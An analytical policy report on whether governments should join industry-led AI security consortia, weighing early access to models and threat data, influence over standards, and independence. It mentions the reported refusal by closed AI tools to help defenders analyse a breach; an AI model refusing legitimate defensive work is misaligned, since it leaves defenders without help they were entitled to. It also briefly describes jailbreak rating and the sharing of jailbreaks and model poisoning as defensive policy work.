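# Should Governments Join Industry-Led AI Security Consortia? Early Access, Influence and Independence

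## What are AI security consortia, and how can a government take part?

An AI security consortium is a group of organisations, mostly firms, that jointly develops standards or tools, or shares information, to protect AI systems and defend against attackers who use AI. Three prominent ones are the Frontier Model Forum (2023), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2024) and the Open Secure AI Alliance (2026). All three are industry-led, meaning that firms founded them and mostly fund and govern them, even where public bodies may take part.

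A national cyber agency that joined one of these consortia could get drafts, tools and warnings sooner, plus some say over the standards. It would also work more closely with companies it has to monitor. The agency defends government networks, so it already runs on software from several of the members. It may also have to investigate one of them after a breach, or advise ministers on a law that would bind them all. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announces the newest of the three consortia, ends with an invitation to governments to join. What membership involves depends heavily on the consortium.

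### From a consortium's draft to a binding rule

A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or Europe's CEN-CENELEC, adopts standards under recognised national or international procedures. ISO's members are national bodies, one per country, and a government that wants to influence a standard normally works through its national body. A consortium sets its own rules on who may join and vote. This usually lets it work faster, but also means that nobody outside its membership has given it a mandate.

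Consortia publish voluntary standards, which are technical specifications that nobody has a legal duty to follow. A standard can still become binding if a ministry requires it in a tender or a bank writes it into contracts with software suppliers. A regulator can also cite it in a rule, or accept compliance with it as evidence that a firm took reasonable care. By then, the firms that drafted the standard have often built their products to fit it, while their competitors still have to adapt theirs.

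Consortium standards can also reach governments through formal standards bodies, though this takes longer. OASIS Open, the non-profit standards consortium that hosts CoSAI, advertises in *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) that formal bodies go on to ratify many of its standards and that government procurement rules refer to them. For example, OASIS approved OpenDocument, a file format for office documents, in 2005. ISO published it as an international standard the next year, and the British government adopted it for sharing editable documents in 2014.

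An agency that stays out of CoSAI may later find CoSAI's text in its own government's tenders. That is a fair argument for joining early, but it is weaker than it seems, because the government writes those tenders and can leave a standard out whether or not it ever had a seat on CoSAI's board.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

*Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024), by two Google security executives, announced CoSAI on 18 July 2024. Google had spent about a year organizing the coalition and offered its own Secure AI Framework, from 2023, as a starting point. The other founders were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. Heather Adkins, quoted in Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards*, said of CoSAI, "It's not an executive order,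 it's not a regulation." Axios also noted that many of the founders already had their own standards for securing AI or were writing them, so part of CoSAI's job was to reconcile those standards.

The work happens in four workstreams, which CoSAI describes on its public code pages:

- **Supply chain.** How to check where a model came from and what went into it. The group extends two existing frameworks, one of which, the Secure Software Development Framework, is a publication of the US standards agency NIST.
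- **Defenders.** A framework to help security teams decide what to invest in as AI changes both attack and defence.
- **Risk governance.** A taxonomy of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard that firms can use to assess their own products.
- **Agentic systems.** Secure design patterns for AI agents, meaning systems that take actions as well as produce text. CoSAI added this workstream after the launch.

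CoSAI's first workstream is already based on a government text, the NIST document. This matters for the decision to join because NIST gained that influence by publishing something useful and did not need a seat in the consortium.

By its first anniversary, CoSAI had produced principles for agentic systems and a framework for defenders, according to a release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025). It has since added a Risk Map, a framework for identifying and reducing security risks in AI systems. All of these are guidance or tools that anyone can download.

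Two bodies run the coalition. The Project Governing Board decides strategy and approves what goes out under CoSAI's name. The Technical Steering Committee advises the board on technical matters, oversees releases and manages the workstreams, according to CoSAI's *J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic Elected*. Rao and Srinivasan co-chair the committee, and a Google employee and a Cisco employee co-chair the board.

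Technical participation is free and open to all developers, so an engineer from a cyber agency could start following the drafts and contributing to them immediately, without a minister's signature. CoSAI's membership page, *Join Us*, promises paying members a seat on the governing board, with one vote per organisation. Members approve specifications, appoint people to the steering committee and elect chairs. They also decide which documents enter the OASIS standards process and when to submit approved work to ISO and its sister bodies, which is when a consortium's text starts to acquire public authority. They get a better view of CoSAI's roadmaps and can vote on every candidate OASIS standard, including those from other projects.

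The annual dues are as follows.

| Type of member | Dues per year |
|---|---|
| Premier sponsor | $70,000 |
| General sponsor, 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 |
| General sponsor, 500–1,999 employees | $19,000 |
| General sponsor, 100–499 employees | $12,500 |
| General sponsor, 10–99 employees | $6,300 |
| General sponsor, fewer than 10 employees | $2,600 |
| Local government agency, national agency from a developing economy, academic body or non-profit trade association | $1,300 |

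The table lists no rate for a national cyber agency from a developed economy because CoSAI doesn't publish one. Such an agency would probably pay by headcount like any other general sponsor, which would mean $19,000 for one with 800 staff and $31,500 for one with several thousand. This is an inference, and the agency would have to ask CoSAI. Either fee would be trivial next to a national security budget, and even the premier rate is probably less than the cost of one engineer working on the project full time. If membership is a significant burden, it is because of the staff time it takes and its effect on the agency's independence.

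### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is smaller and much harder to get into. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. It works on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For membership purposes, the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum identifies best practices, supports research and shares information about threats among firms, governments and others, but it does not lobby. It focuses mostly on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Member firms fund it through fees and fill its operating board.

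A government cannot realistically become a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Membership*, which listed the same six firms in June 2025, requires an applicant to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The applicant must also have processes that could delay or suspend a model's release, and commit to three years of financial support. These criteria are designed for AI developers, so a cyber agency would fail the first one regardless of its money or expertise.

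That leaves a government dealing with the Forum from outside. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists government among the parties that the Forum's exchange should eventually connect, but the March 2025 agreement that started the exchange is between the member firms. Public consultation is more open. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a method for scoring jailbreaks, which are reproducible ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Assessors rate how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily someone could discover and use the technique. Anyone may comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum will then review the comments in consultation with its members, so an agency can argue for a change, but the firms decide whether to make it.

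### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Closed commercial AI tools blocked requests from Hugging Face's defenders for help analysing the attack, because the tools could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The defenders instead analysed more than 17,000 actions by the intruders using a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. NVIDIA based its case for the Alliance on this episode. Members share open models and security tools that defenders can inspect and run themselves. The launch announcement also urged policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on open frontier systems.

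The Open Secure AI Alliance grew quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* counted nearly 40 technology companies at the launch, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reported more than 120 member organisations by 4 August. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that he feared the weaponisation of open-weight models and wanted mandatory safety testing for all models, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that many such initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments step in with laws. This is only his interpretation of their motives, but an agency weighing an invitation should probably consider it.

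An early worry was that NVIDIA largely directed the Alliance, which Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found "a little troubling". On 2 September the Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects in which competitors work together. This makes it easier for a government to join, since its agency would be entering a project at a neutral host rather than a group run by a supplier. However, the new host does not by itself change who does the work.

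One of its projects, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn those affected and recommend controls for recurring failures. The draft proposal names government and standards organisations among the proposed members, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). NVIDIA credits itself, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat with contributing to the initial proposal.

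### The same firms in several rooms

The membership lists overlap a good deal. The table below adds a fourth body, Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June to find, fix and disclose flaws in critical open-source software. The CoSAI column includes both the 2024 founders and sponsors that joined later.

| Firm | CoSAI | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | Akrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
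| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | no | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | no |
| NVIDIA | yes | no | yes | yes |
| IBM | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cisco | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Zscaler | yes | no | yes | yes |

Amazon and Microsoft appear on all three rosters, and every firm in the table has sponsored CoSAI. The *Board of Directors* of OASIS Open, which hosts CoSAI, also includes staff of four CoSAI sponsors (Anthropic, NVIDIA, Microsoft and EY), alongside people from universities and elsewhere. Because of this overlap, a second or third membership gives an agency fewer new contacts than the length of the rosters suggests. If an agency mainly wants to work with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, CoSAI is the only one of the three where it could be a member alongside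 them, because those firms are not in the Alliance and the agency cannot join the Forum.

### What a government can be

Joining a consortium suggests becoming a paying member, which no government has done so far. CoSAI named 36 organisations in total at its launch, in *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Newest Premier Sponsors* (2024) and in its February 2026 list of premier sponsors, and none is a government body. The Alliance's roster of about 120 names includes no ministry or agency either. CoSAI does describe itself as bringing together experts from industry, government and academia, and officials may well take part as individuals, since doing so is free.

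OASIS's rules allow a defence official to chair a project's governing board. NIEMOpen, another OASIS project, maintains a common vocabulary that public agencies use to exchange data, and it lists an official of the US military's Joint Staff as chair of its governing board. The comparison is limited, because NIEMOpen grew out of a government programme and its users are largely public bodies.

An observer attends without a vote. This would add little in CoSAI, where the drafts and the calendar of workstream meetings are already public. A technical contributor writes text or code, or comments on a draft such as SAFE or the Forum's jailbreak framework. For an agency worried about its independence, contributing is the least risky way to take part, but somebody else decides what happens to its contribution.

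Governments can also fund work that a consortium later takes up, which lets them shape what is available for it to adopt without having a vote. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and patch software flaws automatically. One system that debuted there, OSS-CRS, has since become a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026).

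A government can also act as convenor and invite firms to join a group it runs. The US cyber agency CISA wrote a playbook on AI security incidents with contributions from companies, including Protect AI, also a CoSAI sponsor. NIST runs an AI consortium whose members include firms and federal agencies, as OpenSSF (2024) described when it joined. In July 2026 the White House announced another group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A convenor sets the agenda and decides whom to invite, but it also has to find the staff and cannot make firms share their best material. The United States has acted as funder and convenor, and has chaired a board at CoSAI's host, without appearing on the published member lists of CoSAI,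 the Forum or the Alliance.

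## What would a government learn sooner by joining?

Early access means seeing or using something before its general release. In AI security, that can be a draft standard, a security tool, information about threats, or an unreleased model. Consortia share draft standards and some tools, but unreleased models come from individual firms, which choose their own testers. The European Commission spent five months of 2026 trying to get such models. Anyone who promises a minister early access through a consortium should say which kind they mean.

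The best-documented case of model access is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets selected organisations use a restricted model to search software for flaws. As of December 2026 the position is roughly this:

| What | Who sees it early | Lead over the public | Does it take consortium membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's drafts | Anyone who follows them | None | No |
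| The Frontier Model Forum's drafts | Member firms | Until the Forum publishes or consults | Yes, and governments can't join |
| CoSAI's tools | Anyone | None | No |
| Glasswing's scanning tools | Anthropic's partners | About six weeks | No |
| The Forum's threat information | Member firms | Some of it may never become public | Yes, and governments can't join |
| Unreleased models | Organisations the developer picks | About nine weeks for Glasswing's first partners | No |

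### Drafts and tools

CoSAI's drafts are public, so a paying member doesn't see the text any earlier than anyone else. It might learn CoSAI's schedule sooner, because it has a better view of the roadmap. For example, an agency planning a tender for AI agents might find it useful to know in January that CoSAI hopes to finish its guidance on them in June. But an engineer who follows the workstream would probably hear that anyway from the people writing the guidance.

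Staff time matters much more than the membership fee for learning things early. An agency that pays nothing but gives an engineer one day a week to follow the technical meetings would almost certainly know more about what is coming than one that pays $19,000 a year and sends nobody.

Drafts at the Frontier Model Forum are harder to see. According to its *Progress Update*, the Forum has used material that its members shared to develop guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate work or an attack. It planned to tell the public more later. Members therefore learn about this work before the public does, but government agencies cannot become members.

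Tools follow a similar pattern. An agency outside Glasswing was a few weeks behind, and joining a consortium would not have closed the gap. CoSAI's tools are free to download. In Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners built software that helps Claude map a codebase, run several searches at once, sort the results and write reports, as well as a tool that identifies likely targets for attack so that the model checks those first. On 22 May, about six weeks after the programme began, Anthropic offered these tools on request to the security teams of qualifying customers, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cisco, one of the partners, had by then published a specification for building a system like its own.

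### Threat information

Membership would make the biggest difference here, if a government could have it. All the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed the exchange agreement of March 2025, which covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- **Vulnerabilities** in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
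- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who may be behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as signs that a model could help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act autonomously in dangerous ways.

The Forum and its members' lawyers spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections. Competitors who swap confidential information risk breaking antitrust law, and they also worry about giving away trade secrets. The resulting agreement is narrow and voluntary. A firm that has signed can choose to share what it knows about a new jailbreak, and the other signatories must keep that information within the group.

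The Frontier Model Forum later reported that the members had since exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no figures and no example of an attack that a warning helped to stop, so it is hard to tell how active the exchange is. It plans to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier developers. For governments, it says only that it aims to build further channels "as needed". Nothing in its account suggests that a government receives anything through the exchange today.

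The public will eventually read a CoSAI standard, but the members may never publish a working jailbreak, because publishing it would help attackers. An agency inside the exchange would learn things it might otherwise never learn. For example, it could look for signs that criminals were already using a technique that gets a popular model to write attack code.

But members might share less if a regulator joined, because a firm may hesitate to describe a weakness in its own model to a body that can punish it. The European Commission, for example, can fine developers of the most advanced models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A cyber agency with no power to issue fines would probably have a better chance of learning something useful, at least if it could promise not to pass everything on. The Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed incident exchange, SAFE, would include governments, but it is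 still a draft.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give organisations that maintain important software access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could fix their security flaws before attackers obtained a comparable model. Anthropic considered the model better than most people at finding such flaws and feared that a general release would bring large-scale AI-driven attacks. Glasswing writes no standards, its participants have no votes, and Anthropic alone decides who takes part, so it is not a consortium in the sense used here.

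The first group consisted of 12 US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Information Age reported that the only governments with access were the United States and the United Kingdom.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an assessment within a week of the launch. AISI found that Mythos was a significant leap over earlier models but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. Agencies elsewhere in Europe had far less information. Politico contacted eight of them, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked from those talks but had not been able to test it.

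The Decoder attributes the difference to ability. AISI had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and a record of testing at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch, while the Commission's AI Office had struggled to hire. This probably explains much of the difference, although the BSI is a big technical agency and also had to wait. AISI gained its position by dealing directly with developers.

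The Commission kept asking, but according to Cyber Daily, its officials had met Anthropic four or five times by about mid-May without getting as far as discussing access. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman responded by pointing to August, when the AI Office would gain enforcement powers and could obtain access if needed.

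Not everyone thought the delay was dangerous. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that companies were already patching their software successfully with less sophisticated models that anyone could buy. He expected a painful few years but no "doomsday".

On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to join Glasswing. The next day Anthropic announced about 150 new participants in more than 15 countries. Many run power, water, health or communications services, and others maintain code that many organisations depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Australia's signals intelligence agency welcomed its government's inclusion.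 CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* reports that NATO and South Korea's internet security agency also confirmed they were joining.

However, an announcement did not guarantee immediate access. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that a US export order had cut ENISA off in June, and the agency began testing a Mythos model only in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which remained unavailable to the agency, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

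Even CISA, the US government's cyber agency, reportedly got full access only around 10 June, two months after the launch (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). Technology leaders in US agencies complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get or use the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

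The general public did not have to wait long. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The time between the dates above and 9 June is a rough measure of the head start that everyone with early access had.

| Who | When they had access | Compared with Fable 5's release |
|---|---|---|
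| About 50 initial partners | From 7 April | Nine weeks before |
| AISI | By mid-April | Eight weeks before |
| About 150 further organisations | After 2 June, once they met the security requirements | A week before at most |
| CISA (full access) | About 10 June | About the same time |
| ENISA | By 10 September | Three months after |

The last column makes CISA and ENISA look later than they were. Fable 5 has safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking with it, and Anthropic lifted some of them in Mythos 5, the version for approved defenders, so both agencies got something the public lacked. Still, their access was not very early, and neither agency could have gotten it sooner by paying dues to CoSAI. Several CoSAI sponsors, including Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, were in the first group, but probably because their software is so widely used.

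CISA was reportedly using Mythos in July to search government code for bugs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). In a separate government exercise, officials reportedly let Mythos attack classified US systems, and it found vulnerabilities (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

These uses are probably the best argument for getting a model early. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, every government that uses Firefox gets the update, whether or not it took part in Glasswing. But Mozilla won't check a tax authority's own software. A government with a lot of old code that it wrote or commissioned therefore has much more to gain from early access than one that mostly buys standard products.

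### What OpenAI and Google offered

OpenAI approached the Commission while the talks with Anthropic were still making no progress. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted security teams, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). A few days later George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission offering access. The offer required no one to join anything, and Quartz (2026) reported that it also covered European businesses, national governments, cyber authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office.

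This head start differed from Glasswing's. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 itself two weeks before the preview, so European agencies were getting a specialised version of a model already on sale, not weeks of warning about a new level of capability.

OpenAI also had an obvious reason to be generous while a competitor was saying no, and a government can take advantage of that. By September, ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well as Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) mentions EU and national cyber agencies but gives neither the number of agencies nor any results, so it is of little use for judging what the offer achieved.

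Google's Fairwind programme, which opened on 2 September with more than 650 partners, gives early access to a cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and to CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws and writes fixes for them. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) names three groups for the first stage: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and makers of widely used technology. Flynn, a Google vice president, argues that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" in which to strengthen their systems before attackers can use the same capabilities. Google has not fixed the length of that window, which makes it difficult for an agency to plan around.

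Google checks an applicant's background and security history before granting access. Only internal security teams may use the model, and the organisation must track which employees do so and may not share its access with anyone else, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. A national cyber agency therefore couldn't lend the model to a hospital that wanted to examine its own systems. The hospital would have to apply separately. A government would have to apply through a sales relationship, because applications go through a Google Cloud account team, and Google directs organisations that are not yet customers to a page on getting started with its cloud.

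In July the European Commission complained that access to frontier models often depended on decisions made outside Europe, by firms that did not explain their criteria. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises a blueprint by the end of the year describing who should get access and how. It would also encourage developers to tell European bodies early about planned access programmes, but the blueprint will be guidance and will create no new duties for them.

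The United States has also chosen a voluntary arrangement. An order that President Trump signed in June asks developers to let government agencies test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Information Age reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Agencies get access directly from the developer, as they do under the testing agreements of AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

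### What Glasswing found, and how much of it got fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and the people running the software install it. Glasswing's results are much less impressive for patching and installation than for finding flaws, although the most widely quoted figures are easy to misread.

By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products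 without entering the results in Anthropic's public records.

Outsiders can count something else. Anthropic has also used Claude to search open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, and it publishes what happens to the findings. Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
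| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers, some of which may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them, without adjusting for false alarms.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, against 4,866 flaws that maintainers had been told about but had not yet fixed. The counts differ because VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's count of 629 also includes cases where a maintainer released a fix without replying to the report.

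The trend in fixes depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between early September and early November, Anthropic's total of findings rose by almost 12,000, while the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes. But Anthropic's broader count of fixes rose by 208 over the same two months, from the 421 that Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported in September. Patching had slowed relative to discovery but had not stopped.

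Neither 217 nor 629 should be compared with the partners' 10,000 flaws, because the partners were mostly fixing their own products and the volunteers were fixing open-source projects. The November backlog is also a slightly unfair measure of the open-source work. The number of reported but unfixed flaws in the ledger had more than doubled since September, so many maintainers had probably had the reports for less than two months. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may partly explain its tone.

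Even by Anthropic's more favourable count, nearly nine out of ten reported flaws remain unpatched. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the process. In May, some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch.

Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. The curl project, whose software transfers data in billions of devices, assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were low-severity. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of findings across the ledger as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. An agency that receives early findings from a model should expect to do a lot of sorting before it knows which ones matter.

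Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, a commercial tool running on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They did not have to persuade a volunteer to look at a report first. The same would apply to a government searching software it owns, provided it still employs someone who understands the code.

So far, attackers have made little use of the vulnerabilities Claude has found. VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two of them. This could be because early disclosure works or because most of the flaws were never very attractive to attackers. Either way, the figures give little reason to think that ENISA's late arrival has already done Europe much harm.

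### What a month's notice is worth

A hypothetical government agency has 10,000 systems exposed to a newly discovered flaw. A trusted source gives it a patch and a warning 30 days before attackers learn of the flaw. If its staff can patch 200 systems a day, they will have patched 6,000 by then, leaving 4,000 exposed. The number it can patch in time depends on both how much notice it gets and how fast its staff work.

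In 30 days the agency patches 200 × 30 = 6,000 systems. The other 4,000 are still exposed when the attackers arrive, and patching them takes another 20 days. In general, an agency with *N* systems that patches *r* of them a day and has *T* days' notice protects *r* × *T* systems in time, up to *N*.

Another measure is how long systems stay exposed. Without notice, the agency starts with 10,000 vulnerable systems and reduces that number to zero over 50 days. This is an average of 5,000 systems over 50 days, or 250,000 system-days of exposure. With notice, the average is 2,000 systems over 20 days, or 40,000 system-days, which is 84% less exposure.

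But the return falls quickly if the agency is slower:

| Systems patched per day | Days to patch all 10,000 | Protected in 30 days | Exposure left, compared with no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 200 | 50 | 6,000 | 16% |
| 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 49% |
| 50 | 200 | 1,500 | 72% |

If the agency patches 50 systems a day, it gets the same secret warning as everyone else in the programme but still has 8,500 unpatched systems when it faces the attackers. Real organisations may well be nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's research that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

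The example also favors early access by assuming that a patch exists on the first day. If the agency hears about the flaw at the moment of discovery and the supplier then needs two weeks to write a fix, only 16 days remain, enough to protect 3,200 systems at 200 a day. The agency could still use the first two weeks to take other measures, such as disconnecting its most sensitive systems or watching them more closely.

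Early access to a model involves even more steps. An agency that gets a model 30 days before its release still has to find the flaws by running the model on its software, discard the false alarms, and fix the problems or report them to suppliers. Patching can start only after that, when most of the month may have gone. The same staff usually have ordinary updates to install as well. If those take up three-quarters of their time, an agency that could otherwise handle 200 systems a day can handle only 50.

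An agency can improve on these figures by first patching the systems that hold sensitive data. If 1,000 of its 10,000 systems hold nearly all of that data, even the slowest agency in the table could patch those within 20 days. The agency would have to identify these systems itself beforehand, because no consortium can tell it which they are.

Governments also get some time to patch without joining. The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing the details of the flaw. An organisation with 10,000 systems that starts on the day of the patch and covers 200 a day can reach 9,000 of them in that time. This period is not entirely safe, because a skilled attacker can study the patch and work out what it repairs. But an agency that regularly fails to use those 45 days would probably also fail to use another 30 days of early access.

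In the example, doubling the notice protects as many systems as doubling the patching speed, until the agency runs out of systems to patch. But faster patching helps with every flaw, while extra notice helps only with flaws that somebody chose to share.

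## How much say would a government have over the standards?

A government that sponsored CoSAI would have one vote on a board where a few dozen firms have one each. The people who write a document have usually settled its wording before the board votes, and anyone can help write it for free. An agency's influence would therefore depend mostly on how much staff time it contributed. Unlike firms, governments can also refuse to recognise a standard in law.

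### How a draft becomes a standard

Suppose a national cyber agency wants CoSAI's guidance on AI agents to require a record of every action an agent takes, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. The proposal would be subject to the *Open Project Rules* (2022), which cover all open projects at OASIS, CoSAI's host, and to CoSAI's own governance rules, which its board last updated in October 2025.

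Logging would be well within CoSAI's scope, but its 2024 charter leaves out misinformation, bias, and the generation of malware or phishing messages, which governments also care about. OASIS lets a project's board narrow or clarify the scope, but not widen it. An agency that mainly worries about models writing attack code would probably be in the wrong forum, even if it could gather many votes.

The agency's engineer would start by proposing wording. Commenting on a draft takes no paperwork, but anyone who submits substantial text has to sign a licence agreement. If the engineer represents the agency, the agency must sign one too, or OASIS has to decline the contribution. Government lawyers may take a while to review the agreement, so an agency should sign it before it has something urgent to add.

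After that, the engineer mainly has to keep watching for proposed changes. Under CoSAI's governance rules, anyone who proposes a major change should allow at least seven working days for comments, and silence counts as agreement ("lazy consensus"). If someone proposes deleting the logging requirement while the engineer is on two weeks' leave, and nobody else objects, the requirement is deleted. The steering committee picks a lead for each workstream, who should also help decide which changes go into the text. Leads don't have to work for a sponsor, so an agency engineer could become one, and would then have far more control over the wording than a colleague on the board.

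Sponsors have more power once the draft is complete. The leads first secure agreement within the workstream. The steering committee and the board then have five days to review the draft. After that, the steering committee votes and the board makes the final decision.

Guidance can stop there, but turning it into a formal specification requires a special majority, which OASIS defines as at least two-thirds of all voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against. On a board of 36, that would mean at least 24 votes in favour and at most nine against. To block the text, a government would need nine other members to join it in voting against, or 12 others to abstain.

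A specification can become an OASIS standard only after the board has received three statements from users. The board then holds another special-majority vote, and the public gets at least 60 days to comment. Since 2017, OASIS has ended this process by asking its members for objections instead of holding a ballot of the whole membership. An agency that had already adopted the specification could probably supply one of the three statements, which might help the specification more than the agency's vote would.

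| Stage | What anyone can do | What sponsors can also do | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | Propose changes to a workstream's plans | Decide which workstreams exist | Votes |
| Drafting | Write, comment or lead | Nothing extra | Staff time |
| Official release | Comment | Vote on the board | Agreement reached while drafting |
| Specification | Comment | Vote on the board | Votes |
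| OASIS standard | Comment, or report using the specification | Vote to nominate it | Votes and real users |
| Submission to ISO | Lobby a national standards body | Vote on whether to submit it | Votes |

A seat on the steering committee would probably give a government more say over technical questions than a seat on the board. Premier and founding sponsors may each appoint a committee member, but general sponsors, who pay less, may not.

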